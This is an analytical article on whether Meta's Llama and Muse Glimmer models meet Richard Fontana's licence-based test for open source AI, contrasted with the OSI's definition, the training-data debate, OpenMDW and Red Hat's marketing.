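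Some critics suspect that Meta adopted the label with the exemption in mind. Willison, a programmer who stresses that he is not a lawyer, finds the theory credible. *Case-in-Point*, a post on the OSI's forum, argues that no other explanation makes sense because Meta gains too little from the term in ordinary marketing. Yet Zuckerberg had told investors how Meta profits when its software becomes a standard, and a reputation for openness plausibly helps with that. The industry analyst Stephen O'Grady also reminded Willison that Meta had been stretching the term since at least 2017, when it used a custom license for React, its tool for building web interfaces. Meta also denied European companies a license to its newest models, which is hard to reconcile with wanting the European exemption for them.

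### Where the critics agree and differ

The OSI, the FSF and Sandler agree that Meta's license gives users less freedom than the company's language suggests, and each objects to limits on who may use the model or for what. The FSF tells people to stay away from Llama, while the OSI has asked the open source community to press Meta to change the license. Amanda Brock, who heads the British industry group OpenUK, told Saran that the user limit keeps Llama 2 from being open source, but she also welcomed it as "a significant release of Open Technology". Ali Farhadi of the Allen Institute for AI, which publishes the more transparent OLMo models, praised the Llama models as a step in the right direction but insisted that they are not open source.

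The critics also differ over training data. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, told SiliconANGLE that a model cannot be open without transparency about its data, whatever its license allows. The OSI could reject Llama without deciding that question, because the license already disqualified it. If Meta removed the threshold and the forbidden uses from the license but kept its training data secret, the critics would no longer share an objection to the license and would have to settle what else an open source model requires.

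## Fontana's test for open source AI and how it applies to Llama, 2024 to 2026

Fontana, like the OSI, starts with the license. Between 2024 and 2026 he argued for a minimum test for open source AI based on the license, but his remarks on training data did not all support the same position. He nearly always discussed AI licensing in general. Reporters mention Llama in their press reports, but they quote no sentence in which he names it.

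### Fontana's statements, from a floor to a test

In November 2024 Fontana, then Red Hat's principal commercial counsel, spoke on a panel at a Linux Foundation summit. In the ZDNET article *Red Hat's take on open-source AI*, Vaughan-Nichols quotes him asking what corresponds to source code in AI and answering, "That is not clear." Fontana said that some people wanted training data to be open, but that this was "highly impractical" for large language models, which suggested that open source AI might be a utopian aim for now.

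According to the article, Fontana also criticized licenses that claim openness while discriminating against groups or fields of endeavor, which points 5 and 6 of the Open Source Definition address. Vaughan-Nichols only paraphrases this criticism, and the phrase "fake open-source programs", which he applies to Llama, is his own. Fontana may well have had Llama in mind, since Fedora had rejected one of its licenses a year earlier. He said that the Open Source Definition worked because "it set a floor, not a ceiling", and that definitions for AI should deal with licensing first.

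In February 2025 he moderated a panel at FOSDEM, a free software conference in Brussels. The program, FOSDEM's *When is an AI system free/open?*, included the question of whether there are reasons "to tolerate use restrictions in AI model licenses" that people would reject in software licenses, which bears directly on Meta's acceptable-use policy. The panel did not reach that question. The speakers spent most of their time on definitions and training data, and Fontana ended the session by regretting how many issues remained. Some panelists said that Llama was not free or open source. Fontana, as moderator, gave no verdict of his own on Llama, though he called the source code of a model a very difficult issue.

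He spoke more freely at a configuration management conference in Ghent in early 2026, where he made clear that he was not representing Red Hat or IBM. Brockmeier reports that he argued "open source" had become a valuable brand with no owner to protect it, because the OSI had tried and failed to trademark the term. Companies could therefore profit from the term while offering less of what it stands for. His examples included source-available licenses, which let people see and use code but keep restrictions that the Open Source Definition forbids. The software company HashiCorp adopted one that, in his summary, allows use "but not in production". He said companies aim such licenses at competitors without admitting it, and called the licenses "not honest, in that sense".

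Meta's user threshold works similarly. It names no competitor, but it excludes only a few companies, several of which compete with Meta. Fontana did not draw this parallel in Brockmeier's account, which never mentions Llama. One difference is that HashiCorp took away freedoms its users already had, while Meta never released Llama's weights under an open source license.

Fontana was harsher about AI itself. He said that people who build models use the word "open" constantly but "meaninglessly", and that "open source" means little more to the public than that a model is available. He considered this worse than source-available licensing and called it openwashing, which means calling something open to benefit from the name.

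By June 2026 Fontana was giving practical advice about restrictive model licenses. In TechTarget's *A legal minefield* he called them "bespoke, unfamiliar licenses" whose elaborate limits on use may be well intended but are hard to interpret. He said that their unfamiliar terms, emphasis on restriction and unclear drafting together create a legal risk that real open source licenses do not. The article gives the Llama and early DeepSeek licenses as examples before quoting Fontana, who names neither. Its description of the Llama license is partly out of date because it still includes the ban on training competing models.

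His point about interpretation does apply to Llama. Suppose a hospital wants a model to schedule maintenance for its backup generators. Its lawyers would have to decide, with few precedents, whether that counts as operating critical infrastructure, which Meta's policy forbids. The question doesn't arise under the Apache license. But Fontana's contrast holds only for risks that come from the license. A publisher that believes a developer trained a model on its books can sue regardless of the model's license.

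### The minimum test and three models

Fontana told TechTarget that nobody should call something "open source AI" unless it meets two conditions. The developer must release the weights under an open source license, and any software must have an open source license and available source code. TechTarget presents this as Red Hat's position. Fontana also said the open source community agrees that the first condition is the minimum.

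The word "unless" makes Fontana's test a minimum requirement for open source AI, so a model that passes could still fall short for some other reason. Fontana has not published a list of models that pass or fail, so the three results below come from applying his words to the licenses.

Llama 3.1 has one of the milder Llama licenses, but the user threshold and binding use policy still keep it from being open source. The weights therefore fail the first condition of Fontana's test, whatever else Meta publishes with them.

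If a company releases a model's weights under Apache 2.0 but keeps its training data secret, the model still passes Fontana's test as long as any accompanying software is also open source. Apache 2.0 is an open source license, and Fontana called it a good one for model weights because people know it well from software. The test gives no reason to withhold the open source label from such a model, but passing it doesn't establish that the model deserves the label.

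Muse Glimmer, which Meta released in August 2026, is a case of this kind. The Associated Press report on ABC News, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes open-source approach on AI as Meta releases latest model* (2026), mentioned a "permissive" open source license without naming it. The license is Apache 2.0, and Meta's model card applies it to every released file, including the full-precision weights, two compressed versions and the image-processing component. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) gives the same license.

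A few lines in the card do resemble the Llama licenses. Meta treats illegal uses as out of scope, says the model is not intended for people under 18, and refers to a "Usage Policy" with an empty placeholder for the link. Unlike the Llama licenses, Apache 2.0 doesn't make a use policy binding, so these lines read as advice. Meta also lists generating training data for other models as an intended use, though the Llama 2 license prohibited doing this for other language models.

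Muse Glimmer therefore passes Fontana's minimum test. But Meta describes the training data in a single sentence, as a mixture of publicly available data, data from third parties and information from its own products and services. Amanda Brock of OpenUK said in *Meta’s Bold Open-Weight Bet Is Meant to Muse Developers* (Saini, 2026) that the model, unlike Llama, has "a true open source licence", but is not fully open source because Meta withheld the training data and other components.

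Meta's change of license may not extend to its strongest models. According to its model card, Muse Glimmer is generally less capable than Muse Spark, from which Meta derived it, so Meta may have seen less to lose. Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026) reports that the company also planned to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Whether those weights pass Fontana's test would depend on their license, and the "limited commercial terms" that Meta has announced for Muse Spark Open suggest a license that would fail.

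### Whether training data is source code

In 2024 Fontana called it impractical to require open training data. But in Ghent he argued that the models, if thought of as software, don't meet the accepted definitions because their developers don't publish the source code, meaning the training data, and often disclose little about that data. In June 2026 he told TechTarget that there were still "strong arguments that training data is the AI analogue of source code".

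These remarks can be reconciled. A developer may have no right to redistribute the books and web pages it used, and Vaughan-Nichols reports Fontana's warning that detailed disclosure can make a developer a target for lawsuits. Those are reasons not to publish the data, but users who want to study how the model was made still lack it. Fontana came close to saying so in 2024, when he took the impracticality of publishing the data as a sign that open source AI might be out of reach, not as proof that secret data was acceptable.

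His advice to settle licensing first is harder to reconcile with the rest of his position. The Open Source Definition requires source code, and so does the software half of his test. A program distributed under Apache 2.0 without its source would fail both. If training data is a model's source code, a test that ignores it holds models to a lower standard than programs. Fontana could defend that as a temporary compromise or deny that the data is source code. So far he has done neither, so his position is incomplete on the question that matters most for models like Muse Glimmer.

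Red Hat's chief technology officer, Chris Wright, set out the company's view in an early 2025 post that gives the same minimum as Fontana's. Source code usually means the "preferred form" for making modifications, and Red Hat argues that training data doesn't fit this description because there is too much of it and the connection between any one item and the model's behavior is too indirect. Most people who improve a model adjust its weights and never touch the original data. Wright calls the minimum a starting point and encourages greater transparency.

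Wright's argument works well for a company that wants to adapt a model to its own documents, but less well for someone trying to find out why a model treats two groups of people differently, since being able to change the weights doesn't reveal what went into them. Red Hat's own staff disagree about how much this matters. In *What should open source AI mean?* (Brooks, Craven and colleagues, 2025), Erik Erlandson, who leads AI and data science in Wright's office, holds that open weights don't fully capture the transparency or reproducibility that anyone gets from software they can build from source. Jason Brooks, of Red Hat's open source program office, grants that working from a finished model may feel like buying a car with its hood welded shut. But he points out that people can still test such a model by running it, and that only very large organizations could afford to retrain one from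 the raw data.

In his talk in Ghent, Fontana took a position closer to Erlandson's. He proposed adding new freedoms to the traditional ones, including the right to reproduce a system and the right to verify its provider's claims about it. He was talking about software in general, but secret training data would make both rights hard to exercise for an AI model.

### The OSI's definition and Fontana's case against it

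The Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) offers a compromise on training data. According to the Open Source Initiative's *OSI town hall presentation*, a developer must share all the training data that it legally and technically can. It must describe the rest in enough detail for replication and say where others can acquire it, if they can. The developer must also release the code it used to process the data and train the model.

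When asked in Ghent about the OSAID, Fontana called it too complicated, impractical, and "sort of pointless, frankly". He also said its treatment of undisclosed data has "kind of a hole in it". Brockmeier doesn't report what the hole is, but Fontana probably meant that a model can qualify even if some of its data stays secret.

The complaints that the definition is too demanding and that it is too lax can both be true, because the definition is a compromise. An honest developer has to document an enormous collection of data, while a user who wanted the data itself may still not get it. *Open Source to require documentation for the first time for AI?*, a post on the OSI's forum, also warns that the requirement would be hard to enforce. A late draft asked for "sufficiently detailed information", and according to the post, a developer acting in bad faith could supply one useless line and claim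 to have complied.

Some evidence suggests that the definition is hard to meet. In the slides for its *2025 affiliates town hall* (2025), the Open Source Initiative concedes that none of the top commercial releases fit it. TechTarget cites a May 2026 survey in which Stephen O'Grady found 40 models that were not closed, none of which qualified as open source AI. Half had open weights, and the other half were "weights available", the lowest of the open tiers in a scheme that G7 ministers published that June. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable releases it examined came with the information about data that the OSI asks for. Fontana could cite these figures as proof that the OSAID is impractical. The OSI could reply that they show how little the industry discloses, which Fontana also complained about in Ghent.

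Fontana wanted the OSI to withdraw its Open Source AI Definition. In 2025 he ran for the OSI's board on a joint platform with Bradley Kuhn, a longtime free software advocate, and FOSS Force reports that the platform included repealing the definition. In *What do you think of the Open Source AI Definition?*, pchestek asked the candidates for their views, and one reply quoted the platform. The quoted text praised the OSI for taking up the subject but called the push to adopt the definition a hasty mistake.

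Neither man won a seat, and a dispute over procedure drew more attention than the result. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) wrote in *Announcing the new directors of OSI board* (2025) that it had excluded three unnamed candidates because they had not signed its board agreement or had returned it late. Kuhn objected in *I Signed an OSI Board Agreement in Anticipation of Election Results* (2025) that the OSI had demanded signatures within 47 hours, before the candidates knew who had won.

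The Llama licenses fail both the older Open Source Definition and Fontana's minimum, so the dispute over the OSAID does not affect whether Llama is open source. Fontana and the OSI differ on models released under the Apache license with secret training data. The OSAID excludes such a model unless the developer supplies the required information and code, while Fontana's minimum does not settle whether it is open source.

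The OSI has a political argument for keeping its definition. It told its affiliates that lawmakers in Brussels know only two visions of open source AI, Meta's and the OSAID. If that is right, repeal might leave them with only Meta's. But Fontana's simpler minimum standard would also exclude Llama, and the European Commission has already said that limits based on user numbers are disqualifying. The OSI described version 1.0 as a "conversation starter" and planned to fix its major problems by the end of 2026. In November, people on the OSI forum were still asking what would come next.

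### Whether weights need a license

Fontana's test assumes that a license for weights has some effect. Michael Dolan, who runs the Linux Foundation's legal programs, told TechTarget that a file of weights is "basically data" and contains no copyrightable work. A copyright license permits what copyright would otherwise forbid. If copyright doesn't cover weights, Apache 2.0 may grant a permission nobody needs, and it's fair to ask why the "open source" label should depend on it.

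Uncertainty about whether copyright covers model weights weakens restrictive licenses more than open ones. Someone who downloads weights under Apache 2.0 has permission if copyright applies and little need for it otherwise. Someone who has accepted Meta's terms for Llama may have to obey them as a contract even if Meta owns no copyright in the weights. A person who got the files from a friend without agreeing to anything might be in a better position. Few companies would want to build a product on the argument that they never agreed, especially since Meta's terms treat use alone as acceptance.

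Dolan is more persuasive about other kinds of rights. Trade secret law and the special rights that some countries grant over databases might protect weights, but Apache 2.0 deals expressly with copyright and patents. To address this, the Linux Foundation developed OpenMDW (Open Model, Data and Weights) with Amazon, Meta, IBM, Microsoft and others. OpenMDW grants copyright, patent, database and trade secret rights in one document, for whatever the developer chooses to publish, and requires little more than attribution. The Linux Foundation released version 1.1 in May 2026, and Nvidia has adopted the license in place of its own custom terms.

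Fontana found it "fairly straightforward" to apply permissive software licenses to models, and saw no compelling reason to prefer OpenMDW to a standard license such as Apache 2.0. He also expected trouble over an OpenMDW clause that takes away people's rights if they sue claiming that the model infringes a patent or copyright. The Llama 2 license has a similar but broader clause. Many programmers believe that AI companies misused their code as training data, and under OpenMDW they would have to give up the model to sue over that.

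Fontana now works at IBM, which helped develop OpenMDW, so he was declining to recommend a project that his employer had backed.

### Red Hat's work with Meta

Red Hat's marketing is harder to reconcile with the test. In May 2025 Red Hat announced a collaboration with Meta that had begun with support for Llama 4 on Red Hat's AI products from the day the model was released. In the announcement, Red Hat described the work as "enterprise open source AI" and "the open future of AI". About three months earlier, the company had said that open source AI requires weights under an open source license, a requirement that Llama 4's license doesn't meet.

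Red Hat's announcement never directly calls the Llama 4 models open source. Much of it concerns two software projects: vLLM, which runs models efficiently, and Llama Stack, a set of components for building applications. Either can be open source even when the model running on it is not. Fedora, for example, packages a program for running Llama 2 but refuses the weights. Still, a customer who read "open source AI" beside "Llama 4" could easily think the models are open source, which is the impression Fontana complains about.

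There is no sign that Fontana wrote or approved the announcement. Red Hat's failure to follow his test doesn't make the test wrong, but it weakens the test as a description of how Red Hat uses the term. The failure also suggests that Red Hat thought its customers could accept the legal risk of a license like Llama's, though the customers, not Red Hat, have to comply with Meta's terms when they run the model.

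Red Hat also has a commercial interest in how open source AI is defined. It sells products built around IBM's Granite models, which carry a permissive open source license, so a minimum standard based on licensing includes Granite and excludes Llama. But the rule against discriminating between users or uses is far older than either model. Fontana also asked for more transparency than Red Hat's minimum requires when he spoke only for himself in Ghent.
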